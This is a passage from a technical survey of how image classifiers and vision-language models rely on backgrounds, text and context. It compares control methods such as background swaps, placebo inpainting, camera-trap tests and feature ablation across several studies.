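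The ImageNet-9 scores are compatible with some inflation of the gap. MobileNetV3 lost 21.3 points with own-class backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6, while DPN-92, the most accurate of the networks trained on ImageNet, lost 11.4 and had a gap of 7.8. Among the networks trained on IN-9L, AlexNet had both the largest loss and the largest gap. Weaker evidence after pasting would produce this pattern, but so would a network that is worse at recognising objects under any conditions. A network familiar with pasted edges had a gap of similar size in the comparison at the end of the last section, which suggests that the inflation is modest, at least for networks trained on the basic ImageNet-9 set.

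*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) provides direct evidence that accuracy losses do not add up when several misleading changes occur together. Mohammad and Younis tested vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, on *Waterbirds* pictures with combinations of a misleading background, a misleading word in the picture and a misleading hint in the question. Across 25 model-combination pairs, the combined loss differed from the sum of the losses from each change alone by 14 points on average. It was more than 10 points below the sum in 36% of pairs and more than 10 points above it in 8%. Mohammad and Younis note that a combined loss below the sum is expected once a model already gets most answers wrong.

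One remedy is to record the margin as well as the answer. In the invented example, the margin changes by 5 points both before and after pasting, so the composites give the right result. Real networks may not add evidence this simply, and one that gives the background more weight when the object is unclear would also show a larger change in the margin. But recording the margin still avoids the distortion caused by counting only the answers that flip.

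### Comparing one lake with another

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured margins this way in *The Margin Knows the Background*, which is mainly about models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They suspected that a large margin may reflect agreement between a bird and its background as well as evidence about the bird, so they swapped the backgrounds and checked how the margin changed.

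The researchers used three image encoders without further training: two CLIP models, one from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-2B, and SigLIP. Each model compared a picture with the names of 200 bird species, which the researchers pooled into waterbirds and landbirds. They made four composites of each bird in the *Waterbirds* test set, 23,176 in total, and kept the bird's pixels, position and size the same in all four.

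Some swaps changed the type of background, for instance from land to water. The control swaps replaced land with other land, or water with other water. For each swap, the researchers measured the absolute change in the margin of the originally predicted class. They then divided the average for the swaps that changed the type by the average for the controls.

| Encoder | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
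| CLIP (OpenAI) | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that replacing land with water has no more effect than replacing one lake with another. All three ratios are clearly higher. SigLIP still reacts to the change, but less strongly than the researchers' criterion requires, since its interval does not lie entirely above 1.5. The intervals correctly account for the fact that four composites of the same bird are not four independent tests, because the researchers resampled whole birds.

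For OpenAI's CLIP model, replacing the background with another of the same type moved the margin 60% as far as changing the type did (1 ÷ 1.67). For SigLIP, it moved the margin 72% as far. Without this control, an experimenter would have attributed the entire shift from changing the type to the difference between land and water.

The 40% that remains after subtracting the 60% is not the effect of the background's type, because the averages ignore whether each replacement raised or lowered the margin. Suppose replacing one scene with another of the same type raises the margin by 2 points half the time and lowers it by 2 points the other half, for an average movement of 2. If a change of type always lowers the margin by a further 3 points, the margin moves by −1 or −5, for an average movement of 3. The ratio of the two averages is 1.5 and their difference is 1 point, although the change of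 type lowers the margin by 3. Averaging the changes with their signs before subtracting would give the correct 3-point drop.

Sahoo and colleagues do report the direction of the change for accuracy. Accuracy rose for birds moved from an unusual background to their usual type, and fell for birds moved the other way. This held in all 12 comparisons, which covered three encoders, two sets of class names and both kinds of bird. The pattern suggests that the effect isn't just a matter of how easy the bird is to see, since in that case both kinds of bird should do better on the same type of background. The ratio can't rule out that explanation, because a forest is darker and more cluttered than open water, and a change of type might alter the margin through visibility alone.

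The researchers also checked the average of the two class scores, which roughly measures how well a picture matches descriptions of birds in general. Changing the background type moved this average only 1.04 to 1.09 times as far as a control swap did. The average should have moved further if composites of the other type had looked much less like pictures of birds, so the two kinds of swap seem well matched. Changing the type mainly shifted the balance between "waterbird" and "landbird".

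None of this removes the problem of weakened evidence. Every picture in *Waterbirds* is a composite, so the experiment has no unedited birds for comparison. Sahoo and colleagues say that pasting artefacts and differences between scenes limit what one can conclude about causes. The size of the change in accuracy also depends on the test. Mohammad and Younis used a similar control when they swapped *Waterbirds* backgrounds, and accuracy hardly changed in their ten models, although a background can shift the margin in many pictures without changing many answers.

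### Keeping the picture and changing the question

Erasing an object needs a different control from moving it. Mohammad and Younis worked with models that take a picture and a question and answer in words, so they could keep the edited picture the same and vary the question.

They started with 100 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. They erased every labelled example of one kind of object, filled the holes by inpainting and left the objects that usually accompany it. An experimenter might, for instance, erase the keyboard from a desk and leave the monitor and mouse. The model then has to say whether the picture contains a keyboard. As a control, it also has to say whether the same edited picture contains some unrelated object that was never there, such as a giraffe. The model's reliance on context is

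P("yes" to the keyboard) − P("yes" to the giraffe).

A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything scores close to zero, because it also answers "yes" about the giraffe. The same subtraction removes any general disruption that the inpainting causes. An ordinary classifier doesn't take questions, but an experimenter can similarly check whether the scores of unrelated classes change along with the score of interest.

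To test the effect of writing in a picture, the researchers added sentences with opposite meanings. One sentence denied that a visible object was present, and the control sentence confirmed that it was. Both sentences cover part of the picture and add sharp edges, so these features cannot explain a difference between the answers. The tests of the source tag on the horse photographs did not include this kind of comparison with other text.

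Even with such a control, the result can depend on details of the design. The models reacted more to full sentences than to a short label. For six models, a new design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as expected from a single earlier design. Mohammad and Younis therefore averaged over four designs.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit shows how a model responds to editing itself by applying the editing method where it should make no difference. Mohammad and Younis inpainted regions of background as large as the erased object but away from all labelled objects. They made two such edits for each of 99 pictures and measured the change in two small models' log odds of "yes".

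| Edit | Question | Typical change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Inpaint a harmless region | Is the object there? | 0.32 to 0.41 |
| Erase the object | Is the object there? | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| Erase the object | Is the scene indoors? | 0.17 to 0.26 |

A model that assigns a keyboard a probability of 90% would assign it about 86% if its log odds fell by 0.4, but about 25% if they fell by 3.3. The models evidently responded to the loss of the object, and not mainly to the inpainting. Erasing the object also had little effect on the answer about the scene, so the edit did not disrupt the models' predictions in general.

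However, the 3.3 figure measures the models' response to the object, which makes its comparison with 0.4 less relevant to shortcuts. The cue in this experiment is the context left after the object is removed, and its effect is the share of false "yes" answers the models then give. The placebo effect of 0.41 in log odds can shift a probability by at most about 10 percentage points, for example from 45% to 55%. Average reliance on context across 30 models was 0.274, or 27 points. The placebo effect is too small to account for most of that reliance, even if it always pushed answers towards "yes" and the control question removed none of it. This assumes that the other 28 models react to inpainting roughly as the two tested models did.

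The two placebo edits of a picture moved the answer by 0.32 to 0.41 on average, but differed from each other by only 0.14 to 0.18. Much of the reaction therefore did not depend on which region the program filled. Perhaps processing the picture altered it slightly everywhere, or the models reacted the same way to any smooth patch. A matched control can remove a constant reaction like this, whatever its cause.

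A placebo edit is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real edit. For example, plain background is easier to fill convincingly than the place where a person stood in front of a table. The same limit applies to DeGrave and colleagues' 1,000 random patches on X-rays, because few of them can have contained lettering. Nauta and colleagues matched the real edit more closely by inpainting the areas where they had pasted coloured patches, which kept the location and size the same.

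### Traces of the erased object

Erasing harmless regions also cannot show whether the erased object left traces in the image. If a keyboard's shadow remains on the desk, the shadow alone may lead a model to answer "keyboard", and the experimenter would wrongly attribute that answer to the monitor and mouse. Asking about a giraffe does not detect this problem either, because a keyboard's shadow gives the model no reason to report a giraffe.

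Mohammad and Younis looked for such traces by running an object detector on the 100 edited pictures. It still found the erased object in 20 of them. Excluding those 20 lowered average reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228, which implies that reliance averaged about 0.46 in them, twice as high as in the rest.

The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of results (1 would mean an identical order). Traces are therefore a minor problem when ranking models by how much they depend on context, but a serious one when measuring the size of that dependence.

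The lower figure, 0.228, may be wrong. It is still too high if the detector missed faint shadows that another model can pick up. The detector may also have learned that keyboards usually appear with monitors. Some of the 20 pictures may then contain no trace, only context strong enough to mislead the detector too, and dropping them would remove the strongest examples of the effect being studied. People could check for traces by inspecting the suspect regions with the rest of the picture covered, which would hide the context.

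The controls differ in what they can establish:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New background from the object's own class | That cutting, pasting and a new scene explain the whole loss of accuracy | Whether pasting makes the background more decisive, and whether the network relied on details of the true scene |
| Swap for another background of the same type | That any change of scene would move the margin as far | Which feature of the background matters, and how strong its effect is in unedited pictures |
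| Other text of the same size in the same place | That covered pixels or added edges explain the change | Whether similar lettering or another design would have the same effect |
| Question about an unrelated absent object | That the model tends to say "yes", or that the edit confused it in general | Whether the erased object left traces |
| Inpainting of a harmless region | That the editing method alone explains the change | Damage and traces at the place where the object was |
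| Search for traces with a detector | That visible remains of the object explain the whole effect | Traces that the detector misses, and false alarms that the context causes |

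## Do unedited photographs and tests inside the model agree?

Matched controls reduce the effect of editing, but they still rely on edited pictures. Researchers can avoid editing by comparing real photographs taken in different surroundings, though such photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. Researchers can also leave the picture unedited and change the numbers that the network computes from it, but this may make the network behave as unpredictably as editing the picture would.

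### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to take pictures whenever something warm or moving passes. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background changes little, and no photographer chooses the scene. They chose 20 cameras at random from the American Southwest. Each of the 57,868 pictures is labeled either as empty or with one of 15 kinds of animal.

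They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on pictures from odd days at the same ten cameras and on pictures from nine other cameras. The table shows error rates, excluding empty scenes. The cameras took bursts of up to five pictures, and "best of burst" counts a burst as correct if the network labelled any of its pictures correctly.

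| Test pictures | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 |
| Whole picture, best of burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.77 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 |
| Cropped to the animal, best of burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.54 |

On whole pictures, the network made more than twice as many errors at the new cameras. The mix of animals was similar overall in the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Occasional bad pictures don't explain it either, because errors still nearly doubled when one correct answer per burst was enough.

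This agrees with the experiments on composites, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Some of the cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, so the lighting can change with the location. Beery and colleagues list six things that make the animals hard to recognise: poor light, motion blur, small size, obstacles such as bushes, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is visible. *WildIng* (2026), which studies differences between regions using the same collection, describes similar problems. Any of them may be worse at some cameras than at others. A camera beside a narrow path might show nearly every coyote from the side, so a network trained on its pictures would have few examples of coyotes from the front, which another camera might show.

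Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal removes most of the scenery, and it cut the difference from 22 points to 11. The scenery may not have caused half of the difference, though, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognise anywhere. The ratio of errors on new cameras to errors on familiar ones actually rose, from 2.15 to 2.40.

### Common and uncommon backgrounds

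Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted photographs by their backgrounds. Their test collection, CounterAnimal, comes from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, using names from ImageNet's list of classes.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous pictures by hand, along with those in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small.
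3. They labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. They tested a small CLIP model on each animal against each background. If accuracy varied by more than 5%, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group.

This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.9% of those on grass. All the other CLIP models the researchers tested also did worse on the hard photographs. The table shows six of the results.

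| CLIP model | Training pictures | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web pictures | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |

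Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training pictures make CLIP more robust, while more training pictures alone do not. The drops in the table fit this, but the error rates suggest a less favourable view. The better models make fewer errors on both groups, but in all six rows the model makes 1.8 to 1.9 times as many errors on the hard backgrounds as on the easy ones.

The first model's 30-point drop is also partly a result of the selection. If a model recognises an animal 70% of the time against any background, and is tested on 100 photographs for each of five backgrounds, its best and worst scores would differ by about 11 points on average by chance alone. That is enough to put the animal in the collection. The selection did not use the other models, so their drops are better evidence. But they were tested on the same photographs, and a photograph that is hard for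 one CLIP model for reasons other than its background is likely to be hard for the rest.

The bird's pose differs between several of the backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky (55.5% correct) is probably flying, while one on water (79.7%) is probably standing. But vultures are classified correctly more often against the sky (87.8%) than in trees (41.8%), where their wings are usually folded.

Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the two groups. This suggests that the hard photographs aren't simply worse pictures, because bad light or blur should lower any network's accuracy. However, it doesn't show that ImageNet networks depend less on backgrounds in general, since the researchers chose the photographs by a CLIP model's mistakes. Choosing them by an ImageNet network's mistakes might give the opposite result.

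### How many errors come from the background?

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the cause of a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal. They grouped image patches with similar content, blocked the model's attention to one group at a time and recorded how far the score for its answer fell. They counted a mistake as a background error if the patches that mattered most lay mainly on the background. For the other mistakes, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had confused two similar animals.

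The model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a difference of 14.5 points. Background errors made up 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. They account for 1.0 of the 14.5 points if these percentages are shares of all the photographs, and 1.4 if they are shares of the mistakes only. The paper is not entirely clear about which is meant. About 60% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

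This method probably misses some of the background's influence. Suppose a jaguar's body gives 10 points of evidence for "jaguar" and 9.5 for "cheetah", and the grass behind it adds 1 point for "cheetah". The model answers "cheetah" by 10.5 to 10, and would have been right without the grass. But about 90% of the score for "cheetah" comes from the animal, so the method would not count this as a background error. Measuring the difference between the two scores, instead of the score for the chosen answer, would avoid the problem.

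Hiding the background in both groups would be a more direct check. If the difference persisted, its cause would have to be in the animals or in how people photographed them. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to find the objects in several test collections, including CounterAnimal. They then replaced everything else with grey, cropped the picture to the object and classified the result. Accuracy rose in all the collections, but this doesn't establish that the background had caused the errors, because cropping also enlarges the object. One of their two methods for choosing the object's region also uses the correct label, which favours a correct answer.

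*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the unedited pictures in each class by how strongly they showed spurious cues, then compared accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. The classes with large accuracy differences tended to be the same across 89 models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This agreement would arise if the models relied on the same cues, but also if unusual poses or small objects made the same pictures hard for every model.

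### Hard backgrounds for other classifiers

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* handles the selection problem more carefully than CounterAnimal, but every picture in its main comparison is a composite, made by pasting an object from one COCO photograph onto a background from another. There are eight kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and eight kinds of background, such as snow and sea. A pairing gives each kind of object its own kind of background, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings.

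The experimenter split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves and used one half to find the hardest pairing. The other half then labelled composites made from 1,600 new photographs, with an average accuracy of 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The chosen pairing was therefore still harder than random pairings when tested with classifiers and photographs that had not been used to choose it.

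The drop was 7.4 points on the original photographs. The lower bound on the drop was only 1.3 points after adjusting for the search through all 40,320 pairings on those photographs, so the new photographs were essential. CounterAnimal's main results come from the same photographs the researchers used to choose the groups.

The experimenter also checked whether pasting alone affected accuracy by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so the figures of 50.3% and 43.7% cover the other 14.

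Most of the drop comes from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. With these two objects and two backgrounds excluded, the drop for all 20 classifiers was 3.0 points, which was too uncertain to count as transfer under the study's rules.

Compared with plain grey backgrounds, buildings lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while sky and clouds lowered it by 4 to 6. Yet a building in an aeroplane picture isn't unusual, since 37% of COCO's aeroplane pictures contain one. The classifiers may have learned to associate aeroplanes with sky, or the outline may be hard to detect against windows and walls. The study's conclusions cover only composites, so it adds no evidence about unedited photographs.

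### Overwriting a feature inside the network

Between the pixels and the answer, a network computes many intermediate numbers. One of these features, or a weighted combination of several, might be high whenever a picture contains snow. An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on this feature by overwriting it, a procedure called ablation:

1. Give the network an unedited photograph, such as a husky in snow, and record the score for "husky".
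2. Run the network again up to the layer with the snow feature, and replace the feature's value.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from the altered numbers, and compare the new score with the old one.

Let *h* be the list of numbers at that layer, and let *v* be a list of the same length that describes the direction in which snow changes them, scaled to length 1. The product *v*·*h* is then the amount of snow in the representation. Replacing it with a new value *c* gives

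*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* + *c* *v*.

The experimenter can set *c* to zero, to the feature's average over many pictures, or to its value on another picture, such as one of a husky on grass.

Replacing a feature's value with zero or with its average can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature is about 2 in pictures without snow and about 10 in pictures with snow, and that a quarter of the pictures have snow. Zero is then lower than any value the later layers received in training. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, which is just as unusual because real pictures give values close to either 2 or 10.

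Copying the 2 from a husky on grass avoids an unusual value, but it can still create an unusual combination. The snow feature then has a value typical of scenes without snow, while other features still represent white ground and bluish shadows. The later layers may react to this mismatch as unpredictably as a whole network reacts to a black rectangle.

A classifier may also give the same answer after a feature is removed even if it normally uses that feature, because later layers can make up for the loss with other features that carry the same information. Researchers call this the Hydra effect. Changing only the numbers that go into the last layer avoids it. Another option is to leave out features and retrain the last layer, as Bykov and colleagues did with features sensitive to watermarks, but the result then applies to a new classifier.

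### Taking a watermark out of the representation

Zaigrajew and colleagues made their changes in the last list of numbers from three image encoders, and trained a small classifier on each encoder's output. To find the direction of a watermark, they used 500 pairs of pictures with and without it. They then set the amount in that direction to zero and measured how much of the watermark's damage remained:

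damage left = (accuracy without watermark − accuracy with watermark after removal) / (accuracy without watermark − accuracy with watermark).

A value of 0% means the removal restored all the lost accuracy, and 100% means it restored none. The table shows results for the SigLIP encoder on two combinations, which the paper calls "husky on cat" and "church on goldfish". In each, the watermark is apparently the name of one class on pictures of another. The detection score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well each direction identifies the watermark on the goldfish pictures.

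| How the researchers found the direction | Detection score | Damage left, husky on cat | Damage left, church on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier that separates marked from unmarked pictures | 0.97 | 39% | 69% |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.77 | 11% | 19% |
| Main direction of the differences within pairs | 0.54 | 4% | 15% |
| Main direction of variation among all the pictures | 0.20 | 360% | 260% |

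The direction that detected the watermark best was a poor choice for removing its effect. The direction computed from the differences within pairs was much worse at detecting the watermark, but removing that direction restored 85% to 96% of the lost accuracy. A feature can therefore reveal a cue without carrying most of the cue's influence on the answer.

The last row provides a comparison similar to a placebo edit. Overwriting the wrong direction made the loss on marked pictures about three times as large and lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by about 9 points. Overwriting the direction from the differences within pairs caused no measurable loss on unmarked pictures.

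These results also help separate the watermark's influence from the effect of covering the object. If the text had hidden what the encoder needed to recognise a cat, changing one direction afterwards could not have brought that information back. When the same methods were tried on pictures with noise or blur, which do destroy detail, even the best one left 81% of the damage from blur and 93% from noise. The information about the cats and goldfish must have survived the watermark, which mainly pushed the answer in a particular direction.

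However, the researchers chose especially damaging combinations of watermark and class, so these cases may not be typical. A model trained on captions may also recognize the written word "husky" and predict that class. This differs from the carton shortcut, in which the text never names the object.

Cues in real pictures are harder to remove cleanly. On skin pictures, removing the difference between the averages changed the accuracy of a classifier based on the DINOv2 encoder by 9.0 points even when the cue was absent, compared with only about 1.6 points for removing the direction from the linear classifier. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the success of removal only with artificial watermarks and distortions, because a natural photograph has no copy without the cue. Their test inside the model therefore still needs edited pictures to check that the removal worked.

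*From What to How* examines CLIP's internal components without overwriting anything. The method flags components that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of a class, and people then inspect what these components respond to. This revealed more than 220 failure cases, including spurious cues, text in pictures and class names with two meanings, such as "crane". Unlike a search for a known watermark, the method can find cues that nobody suspected.

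### Can a model separate an object from its background?

Removing a background this way would be easier if an encoder's output for an image were the sum of its separate outputs for the object and the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this with 300,000 composites of COCO objects and random scenes. They compared the output for each composite with that sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

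The average similarity was about 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, and 0.72 for vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that SigLIP 2 and CLIP represent a scene largely as the sum of its parts, with the background still strongly present.

High values are partly expected because these encoders place all natural pictures in a narrow range of directions. If any two pictures had a similarity of 0.7, one picture would already have a similarity of 0.76 to the sum of two unrelated ones. Repeating the comparison with mismatched objects and backgrounds would show how much of the 0.91 depends on what the composite contains.

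Zaazou and Thomas retrained the encoder instead of overwriting the background's part, so their results don't show how much the original model had relied on the background. For each object, they averaged the encoder's outputs over many random backgrounds, then trained the encoder to produce that average on any background. On *Waterbirds*, accuracy in the worst group exceeded 90% when bird and background were perfectly correlated in the classifier's training pictures. CLIP without any retraining scored 51.3%.

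In one variation, the researchers replaced the averages with two random targets, one for each class. The encoder still reached 90.2% in the worst group on composites, but only 11.7% on real photographs. A model can thus learn to ignore the backgrounds in composites without becoming any more reliable on real photographs, so a good score on composites alone is not enough. The researchers report that their full method does carry over to real photographs.

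### Which results does a second method support?

Unedited photographs support the general finding that classifiers do worse when familiar surroundings change. The evidence comes from camera traps, CounterAnimal, and tests of X-ray classifiers at other hospitals. The tests inside SigLIP support a narrower claim about watermarks, that text can change the model's answer without hiding the object.

The background seems to cause a much smaller share of errors in real photographs than in edited ones. Agarwal and colleagues also used a generative program to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. In CounterAnimal, they attributed only 1.0 to 1.4 points of the difference between the groups to background errors. The 23.8-point drop includes the effects of the editing program, while the CounterAnimal figures probably miss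 cases in which the background led the model to mistake one animal for a similar one. The true effect of changing the background may well lie between these figures, but neither experiment measures it.

Neither unedited photographs nor tests inside models have confirmed the size of the background gap in ImageNet-9, because the object also varies between the unedited photographs and the tests inside models used other pictures. Unedited photographs give some evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the source tag, since it detected more of the horses in tagged photographs, but no test seems to have removed the tag's contribution inside that classifier. The same is true of the markers on X-rays and the coloured patches beside skin lesions.

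The link between Chinese text and cartons also has not been tested on unedited photographs. Researchers could probably test it by collecting photographs of other products from the websites that supplied the carton images, where sellers may have added similar watermarks. If ImageNet classifiers called these products cartons more often than similar products without text, pasting text into the images could not be the cause.
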